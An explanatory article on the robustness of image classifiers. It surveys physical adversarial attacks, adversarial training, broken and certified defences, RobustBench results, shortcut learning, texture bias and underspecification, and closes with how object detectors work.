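To change the pixels of a picture, an attacker has to get between the camera and the model. Changing the object itself is more worrying because it doesn't require that access. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers for a real stop sign, designed to make a road-sign classifier choose a particular wrong answer. They succeeded in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the classifier took the stop sign for a speed limit sign, and proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, so that the attacker doesn't have to touch the sign.

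Other researchers doubted that such attacks mattered for driving, because a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested printed pictures of stop signs with adversarial changes made by three methods. Most of the changes stopped working when the camera moved, and more failed as the distance grew. The viewing angle also affected whether they worked.

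In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then tried the stickers on two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both still found the stop sign. The road-sign classifier had received a picture already cropped to the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance, whereas a detector first has to find the sign in the whole scene.

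Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded to the problem of distance and angle by including it in the optimisation. Instead of finding a change that works on one picture, their method looks for a colouring x′ of an object that maximises

the average over t of log P(wrong answer | t(x′)),

where each t is a random way of viewing the object, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. A penalty keeps the colouring close to the original. At every step, the computer draws a new batch of views, works out how each point on the surface affects the wrong answer in each view, and adjusts the colours to suit the average.

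Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with colouring designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave some other wrong answer 16 times, and recognised a turtle twice. It correctly labelled every photograph of a turtle printed with the original colouring. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was less successful. The classifier labelled 59 photographs of it "espresso" and 10 correctly. A colouring that must work from more viewpoints generally has to differ more from the original.

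The turtle shows that an attack can survive changes of viewpoint. But the researchers had full access to the classifier, and a classifier that labels single photographs is only one part of a self-driving car's system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five attacks on complete driving systems. On average, the attacks hid the stop sign from the detector about 45% of the time, but none made the car run a stop sign at the usual speeds for roads that have them.

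The attacks failed because the car had a *tracker*, software that follows each object from one video frame to the next and retains it through brief gaps in detection. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in five consecutive frames would be 0.096⁵, or about one in 120,000. An attack can therefore have a high success rate on single frames and no effect on the car, though this result applies only to the attacks of the time.

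The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes an attack that did affect what a car would do, in which stripes and other repeated patterns disrupt stereo cameras. These cameras estimate distance by comparing pictures from two lenses a short way apart. The software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. Nearer points shift more. Suppose that for one camera the distance in metres is 300 divided by the shift in pixels. A point on a fence that shifts by 20 pixels is then 15 metres away. But if the fence has identical stripes every 10 pixels, the software may match the point to the next stripe, measure a shift of 30 pixels and put the fence at 10 metres.

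The team, led by Sara Rampazzi, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated its distance from part of the other vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern didn't have to cover the whole scene. A fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

The weakness appeared in both AI models and traditional algorithms that learn nothing from data, so it can't be blamed on deep learning alone. Unlike the change to the panda image, the stripes are visible to everyone. Rampazzi's team designed a separate fix for each type. One lets the traditional software recognise a repeated pattern and avoid the false match, and the other modifies the design of the AI models. Rampazzi prefers modifying the design to adding more striped examples to the training data, which would leave the cause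 in place.

### Training against an attacker

The obvious defence is to put adversarial examples into the training data with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this, using the fast gradient sign method to make new examples throughout training, and the network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

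Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such *adversarial training* as a single formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, and the trainer solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep even this worst loss small. Mathematicians call this a *minimax problem*. Ordinary training is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

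If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and get the worst loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those pictures. The fast gradient sign method solves it only roughly, because it takes one large step and assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout. Mądry and colleagues found that when larger changes were allowed, networks trained on these one-step examples learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to a stronger one.

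They used *projected gradient descent* instead. It starts from a random point within the permitted range, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and brings any pixel value that has moved too far back to the limit. On colour photographs, they took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8 each time they used a training picture.

Seven steps might not have been enough to find anything close to the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks and one of them could be much higher than the rest. The researchers started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the peaks it found all had similar heights. This suggested that other attacks based on gradients wouldn't do much better, though a much higher peak could still exist.

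The network's size also mattered, because keeping the same answer in a whole region around each picture requires a more complicated boundary between categories. Under adversarial training, some small networks that could learn the ordinary task put every picture in the same category.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The adversarially trained network was right on 87.3% of unaltered test pictures, down from 95.2% with ordinary training. Under the strongest attack the team tried, which changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, it was right on 45.8%, a result they called "far from satisfactory".

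### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to do better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Their designers claimed, without proof, that all nine could resist an attacker who knows everything about the network. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, sometimes without the designers realising it. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

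Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network sees it. A very small change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker can't use it to work out which pixels to change. Images that fool the network still exist, because a slightly larger change can move a pixel to the next level.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way to approximate the gradient that these defences hid. Their attack runs the picture through the full defence to get an answer, but treats the rounding step as if it changed nothing when it works backwards to compute the gradient. Rounding changes a picture only slightly, so the resulting gradient is roughly right, which is good enough over many steps. Some defences altered the picture at random so that the gradient kept changing. The attack handled these by averaging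 the gradient over many random alterations, the same technique that produced the turtle.

Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh kept 55%, but it was tested on handwritten digits, a much easier task. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, about what they had reported.

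The paper also lists signs that a defence is suspicious. One is that a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, and another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. A third is that attacks sometimes fail even when the attacker may change the picture without limit, since replacing every picture with plain grey would defeat any classifier. Defence is difficult because an attacker needs only one method that works, so the designer has to show that there are none.

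### Certified defences

A *certified defence* gives a mathematical proof that no change to a particular picture, up to a set size, can alter the model's answer. The proof covers even changes that nobody has thought of yet.

For a linear model, it takes one line to prove whether small changes to the inputs can reverse an answer. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an attacker who may change each by 0.01 can shift the score by at most 1. If the model answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, the attacker can reverse that answer for a picture with a score of 0.8 but not for one with a score of 1.5.

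One common approach for deep networks does similar arithmetic layer by layer. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, works out the lowest and highest output each unit in the first layer could then produce, and passes those ranges to the next layer. If the lowest possible final score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for everything else, the answer is certified. The ranges tend to grow too wide because the calculation allows every unit to reach its extreme at once, which may be impossible for any real picture. As a result, many safe pictures get no certificate, and designers have to train networks specially to keep the ranges narrow.

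This can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench, a public table that ranks defences, includes a 2020 network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. The strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points too low. But the network is right on only 44.73% of unaltered pictures.

A certificate also covers only the type of change in the proof. One for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value does not cover stickers or a rotated turtle. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

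### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench was a response to the confusion over broken defences. It runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, against every network. The share of test pictures that a network still gets right is its *robust accuracy*. This is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might exist, so the table also records the lowest accuracy that anyone has found by other means. In the copy from April 2026, the progress on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 looks like this:

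| Training method | Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| The same idea with extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With 50 million computer-generated pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million computer-generated pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

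The ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. The 2018 method's robust accuracy has fallen by less than two points since its authors tested it, despite years of better attacks, which is a good sign that its resistance is real. Robust accuracy rose by about 15 points from that entry to the 2019 one, then by only 14 more over the next five years.

The network in second place shows why the extra column is useful. It adds a processing step to the 2024 leader and scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first. Another attack uses the trick from 2018, replacing the added step with an approximation when computing gradients. This lowers the network's score to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the network it was meant to improve.

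Nobody has overtaken the leader in the table since. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel went through RobustBench again and counted 98 robust networks in this category, none from later than 2024.

Bunzel mainly studied how much accuracy on unaltered pictures networks lose when they are made resistant. The 98 networks averaged 87.49% on these pictures, 12 points below the best ordinary network, which scores 99.5%. Part of that gap exists because robustness researchers tend to use older designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points. The 2024 leader makes errors on 6.3% of unaltered pictures, more than twelve times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network. A company that doesn't expect anyone to attack its pictures would get many more everyday mistakes from a resistant network.

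### Would more computing power solve it?

The leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, wanted to know why such a small problem remained unsolved, and whether researchers had used too little computing power. With a ten-step attack, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a normal training step.

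They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources.

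According to the formula, the previous record holder had too many weights for its amount of training data. Using the same amount of computing, the team trained a network less than a third of the size on more pictures and raised robust accuracy by about 1 percentage point. With more computing, they reached 73.71%.

It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, even with perfect training pictures. Reaching its estimate of human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record network had needed a little over 10²¹. The forecast extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten from a single family of networks, and a better training method could make it obsolete, so it is better evidence that scaling up this method is impractical than that robust accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

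To investigate the cause of the ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team classified the altered versions by eye. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

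Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. The researchers judged 727 of them "invalid", based on the answers of the three people and of GPT-4, a multimodal model from OpenAI. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest had become too unclear to recognise. An attack on an ordinary network adds something like static, but fooling a network that resists static often requires a change that makes the picture start to look like the wrong answer. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a limit of 8/255 sometimes allows such a change.

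The comparison with people is rough. It used only three people, all researchers who knew the purpose of the study, and the assumption about the 7,371 other pictures favours them. The attack also targeted the network's weights, and nobody can compute the equivalent change for a person's brain, so the 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them.

Still, the study separates two kinds of error that the RobustBench score combines. Calling a picture a bird is hardly a mistake when people see a bird too. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and people's estimated accuracy rises to 96.46%. Among the remaining pictures, the most robust network in the table got 1,902 wrong, about 19% of the full test set, even though the right answer was still visible.

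## From 2016: right answers for the wrong reasons

An adversarial attack requires someone to alter the input. Models also fail on ordinary inputs when they rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in training, as the horse classifier did with a copyright tag. Researchers call this a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the usual tests but fails when conditions change.

### Snow, hospitals and grass

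Researchers created the best-known shortcut on purpose. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two animals apart from the outputs of an early layer of a Google network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

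To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. The classifier had got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw explanations from LIME, a method that changes parts of one input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. After that, only three still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

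The researchers deliberately chose training pictures in which snow perfectly separated the wolves from the huskies. The husky example is therefore better evidence about the students than about image classifiers, although people often cite it as proof that classifiers look at backgrounds.

A less famous example in the same paper, which was not rigged, uses posts from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. Headers and authors' names in the posts often give away the group. A classifier trained on the original posts was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, while one trained on posts with many of these clues removed was right on 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so anyone who chose between them by test accuracy would have picked the worse one.

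*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A deep network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana AUC is uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.885, is below 0.931.

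The 0.931 looks suspicious even without Indiana. When the researchers scored the two training hospitals separately, the same network managed only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its success on the mixed set must therefore have come from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't require finding any pneumonia. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, a model that looks only at the hospital ranks them correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count as ties, worth half each, so its AUC is about

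0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model.

They also trained a network just to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. That proves the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the team assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two hospitals. When it was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the network's score on the two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

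Backgrounds can mislead a classifier just as hospitals can. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery and two colleagues gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It recognised a cow in a pasture. For one cow on a beach, its main labels described the water and shore but not the animal, and it identified another only as a "mammal". A few photographs can't show how common the problem is, but these results are what one would expect if nearly all the cows in the model's training photographs were on grass.

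### Why training prefers shortcuts

Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains equal numbers of cows and camels. In 95% of them the background matches the animal, with grass for cows and sand for camels. A rule that looks only at the background will score

- 95% on held-out pictures from the same collection;
- 50% on pictures with random backgrounds;
- 5% if the backgrounds are reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass.

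Nothing in the loss penalises this rule, and the arithmetic of training can even favour it over a better one. Let the label be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and give the model two inputs. The background input is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The shape input is always right but faint, at +0.1 for a cow and −0.1 for a camel. If a logistic regression starts with both weights at zero, its first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average of label × input:

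background: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90
shape: 0.1

The background weight grows nine times as fast as the shape weight. Since the background input is also ten times as large, it contributes 90 times as much to the score after this first step. The model soon gets 950 of the pictures right, and only the 50 exceptions still have a high loss. The model could learn to use shape from these, but a large network can also memorise them.

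*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to settle on the simplest pattern that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) tested it with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, either of which was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to roughly chance, even though the vehicles still predicted the label.

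That test was artificial, but Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found something similar in cancer diagnosis. They photographed prostate tissue with an infrared microscope that measures ten wavelengths, then applied the usual stain and photographed it in colour. The infrared pictures contain more chemical information, but networks trained on them to detect tumours were right on 76.4% of test pictures, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on pictures of the stained tissue.

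The infrared pictures did contain the necessary information. When the researchers used software to convert them into imitation stained pictures and trained a network on those, the network reached 83.2% accuracy. They then removed all the spatial detail from each infrared picture, leaving only its average value at each of the ten wavelengths. A network trained on these pictures lost less than half a percentage point, while networks for stained tissue lost more than 20 points after the same treatment. The infrared networks had learned to use the overall chemistry, which was enough to get most pictures right, and had learned next to nothing useful about the arrangement of cells. Oh and colleagues point out that nobody would have noticed this from the infrared accuracy alone, because 76% looks acceptable.

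### Shortcuts as a game

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns a shortcut early, but not why it sometimes relies on the shortcut less later. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studied this with coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and colour usually indicated the answer. It learned to use colour almost at once, and only later came to rely mainly on the digit itself.

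To measure the reliance on colour, they compare pairs of pictures. Some pairs differ in colour but belong to the same class of digit, and the others have the same colour but belong to different classes. For each kind of pair, they take

S = (how often the model gives both pictures the same answer) − (how often the true labels agree).

The *shortcut bias* is half the difference between S for the same-colour pairs and S for the different-colour pairs. A model that looks only at colour always gives the same answer to both pictures in a same-colour pair, though they never have the same label, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. It never gives the same answer to both pictures in a different-colour pair, though they always have the same label, so S = 0 − 1 = −1. Its bias is therefore (1 − (−1))/2 = 1. A model that looks only at the digit has a bias of 0, because S is 0 for both kinds of pair.

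The theory treats each training picture as a player in a game with two strategies, pushing the network's weights towards using colour or towards using the digit. Each update averages the pushes from a batch of pictures, and a picture's payoff is how much the update lowers its own loss. The payoff is higher when a picture pushes in the same direction as the average, so a strategy that is already common tends to spread. Colour has an early advantage because training first picks up the feature that accounts for more of the variation in the data.

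Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model eventually relies on the shortcut if every update uses the whole training set, but on the correct feature if updates use small random batches. In their experiments, smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the pictures increased it, although the noise contained no information about the label.

The proof assumes that the network has already split into two separate parts, one for each feature, and that there is only one shortcut. Small batches don't solve the problem in practice either. Nearly everyone already uses them, and Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia networks with them.

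### Texture and shape

Copyright tags and hospital markers are flaws in particular collections, but texture is a possible shortcut in almost any photograph. An object's surface often reveals what it is, so a network could learn to recognise fur, feathers or bark and make little use of the object's overall shape.

To find out whether shape or texture matters more, Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. For the altered one, its top three answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri", a kind of lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%). According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people who saw hundreds of such pictures chose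 the shape almost every time, while the four algorithms in the study leaned towards the texture.

The networks may use more than texture. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) scrambled the overall shape of objects while keeping small sections of the outline intact. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same answers as before. When the researchers instead changed fine details of the outline, people had no trouble but the networks failed. The researchers concluded that networks can use short stretches of edge but have no access to the shape of the whole object.

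Others dispute that conclusion, or at least how far it goes. A picture of a cat with elephant skin forces the model to choose between shape and texture. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out, the choice shows which cue the model follows when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on each in an ordinary photograph, where they agree. A network that answers "elephant" may still have information about shape in its middle layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakens one cue at a time, by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces to destroy the overall shape, blurring it to remove the texture, or converting it to greyscale to remove the colour. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also avoids the forced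 choice. It uses pairs of pictures that show different objects but consist of the same pieces in different arrangements, so a model can't recognise both from the pieces alone. A model's score on these pairs helps predict how well it does on other tests of robustness.

The preference for texture also depends on training. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a network with 22 billion weights chose shape much more often than earlier networks had, though still less often than people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training smaller networks in a way modelled on how infants' eyesight develops. One version chose shape in 70% of conflicts between shape and texture, and its accuracy was 65.0%, against 63.0% for the same network with ordinary training. Another chose shape in 83% of conflicts but was 4.3 points less accurate. Children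 aged four to six choose shape about 88% of the time.

Such percentages can make a network look better at recognising shapes than it is. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a study in *PLOS ONE*, tested five leading networks on pictures in which the outline was the only clue to the shape. On average, the networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so in more than a third of trials their answer matched neither. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials. The tests were not identical, because the researchers told people which cue to name, but the networks would have fallen far short of people even if the study had accepted either answer as correct.

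A September 2026 study in the journal *iScience*, by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, is the largest comparison so far. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third type filled the picture with small copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) gives an example in which the AI mistook cats for a crossword puzzle.

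Silhouettes avoid the problem with the elephant-skinned cat because they have no texture to compete with the shape. A network that fails on them is poor at using the outline alone, but some of the failures may occur because silhouettes are unlike most training photographs. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the gap as a structural problem that more data or larger networks won't solve. With so many networks tested, the fault is unlikely to lie in any single design. But tests of finished networks can't rule out that different training would help, and the infant-vision experiment suggests that training matters a good deal.

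### Models that tie on the test

*Underspecification* means that many models fit the training data and pass the test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Chance may determine which of these models training produces. The problem is especially likely in deep networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier many times and changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test. On pictures with changes such as blurring or altered contrast, their accuracy varied much more. The team found the same pattern in networks that look for diabetic eye disease. Copies that tied on the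 usual test did not tie on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. (The seed can also change the premiums that a neural network calculates for an insurer.)

*Why Should I Trust You?* shows that models with nearly equal validation accuracy can perform very differently on test data. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless inputs to a set of documents. In the training and validation data, each input appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so it helped predict the answer. In the final test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless. The researchers trained pairs of random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose final test accuracy differed by at least 5%. No one could have picked the better model of a pair from the validation scores. Because the researchers selected such pairs,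 the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

A developer can detect this problem by training several copies of a network and comparing them on unusual inputs. Simplicity bias is harder to detect that way, because every copy may learn the same shortcut. Two pneumonia networks trained with different seeds could agree on every patient while both rely on the patient's hospital.

### Remedies and their limits

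The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input. In the experiment with religious discussion groups, Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers with no training in machine learning the words the classifier relied on and asked them to delete any that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took each worker a total of about 11 minutes, the classifier did much better on the web pages, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. This works for words because a person can recognise "posted by" as irrelevant. An X-ray has no single input that identifies the hospital, so a person can't delete it in the same way.

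A second approach changes what training tries to achieve. The 1,000 photographs of cows and camels fall into four groups:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

The background rule has an average error rate of 5%, but it gets every picture wrong in the two small groups. *Worst-group training* replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

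min over θ of [ max over g of the average loss in group g ],

where θ is the network's weights and g is one of the four groups. This has the same form as adversarial training, with groups of pictures in place of changes to the pixels. The background rule now looks terrible, because its loss in the worst group is as high as it can be. But somebody has to know about the shortcut in advance and label the background of each picture. A large network may also memorise the 25 pictures in each small group, after which the training loss no longer reveals that it will fail on new ones.

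*Last-layer retraining* takes less work. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small balanced set, say 25 pictures from each group. In this set the background matches the animal only half the time, so the average of label × background is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and giving weight to the background no longer improves the predictions. The method depends on the earlier layers having already learned to detect the animal. That is often plausible, given the evidence that information about shape can survive in the middle layers of a network that ignores it. It is much less plausible for the infrared networks, whose earlier layers had learned too little about how the cells were arranged for a new last layer to use. Oh and colleagues tried a wide range of existing methods for making networks more robust, and the problem persisted.

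All these remedies need information from outside the training data because, as Alavi (2026) explains in *Peel, Don't Whack*, two different processes can produce the same training pictures and labels but differ in which feature will stay reliable. Analysing the pictures alone can't show which feature that is. One source of extra information is *edits*, altered copies of the training pictures that change a suspected shortcut and keep the label. If a developer gives the cows random backgrounds, a network trained on the edited pictures learns to ignore the background.

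Real collections have several shortcuts, and the edits usually cover only some of them. Alavi analyses what happens then in a simple linear model. A cue that agrees with the label in a share p of the training pictures gets a strength of

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the animal's shape agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures, the background in 95%, and a photographer's watermark in 80%. Their strengths are 2.197, 2.944 and 1.386. On a picture in which the shape is clear, the model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is above zero. For a cow on sand with the watermark typical of cow pictures, the total is

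2.197 − 2.944 + 1.386 = 0.639,

and the model answers "cow". Now the developer notices the watermark and uses edits to make it random, so the model stops using it. The total for the same picture becomes

2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747,

and the model answers "camel". The watermark had been helping to outweigh the misleading background. Researchers call this the *Whac-a-Mole effect*, after the arcade game, because suppressing one shortcut increases the harm from another.

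The total for the hardest case, a cow on sand with a camel's watermark, rises from −2.133 to −0.747, so the model still gets it wrong, but by a smaller margin. Alavi proves that in this model, covering another shortcut never reduces accuracy on the worst group, even when it makes some other group worse. The developer also doesn't need to cover every shortcut, as long as the remaining ones are together weaker than the feature that should decide the answer. For example, making the background random and leaving the watermark alone gives the hardest case a total of 2.197 − 1.386 = 0.811, so the model gets every group right.

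Software that replaces a background may also damage the animal or change it into something else, and the automatic check may miss this. Under the paper's formula, the model with random backgrounds still gets every group right if fewer than 12.5% of the accepted edits are faulty. If the watermark is random too, the limit rises to 50%. The limit can be far lower when a remaining shortcut agrees with the label in every training picture. In a simulation of that case, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights made the model more tolerant of faulty edits.

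These results come from a linear model. Alavi also trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a patch in the corner, and they behaved in broadly the same way. The paper also tests a procedure that looks for shortcuts by comparing the pictures a model gets wrong with those it gets right most confidently. Given a library of exact edits, the procedure picked the right ones and beat methods that use group labels on two standard benchmarks, including one of birds on mismatched land and water backgrounds. When it had to generate its own edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

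## From 2016: unusual objects in detection and driving

A copyright tag or the style of one hospital's X-rays can cause a model to make mistakes on pictures that closely resemble its training data. Driving also exposes a model to things that were rare or absent in that data. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, suggest that the view may have been too unlike anything in the software's training pictures.

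### How a detector finds an object

An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. A car needs an *object detector*, which has to find and locate every object in the picture. It outputs a list of detections, each with a rectangular box, a category and a score.

The detector starts with many candidate boxes of different shapes and sizes, spread over the picture. For each box, it computes a score for every category on a fixed list. COCO, a collection of photographs that researchers often use to train and test detectors, has 80 categories, including elephants, cups and couches. The detector then discards every box whose highest score is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

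Several boxes usually remain around the same object, so a step called *non-maximum suppression* removes the duplicates. It measures how much two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in all, so the overlap is about 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other.

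In a car, the tracker follows each object between video frames and works out the object's speed and direction from its successive positions. Other software then predicts where the object will go and plans the car's path.

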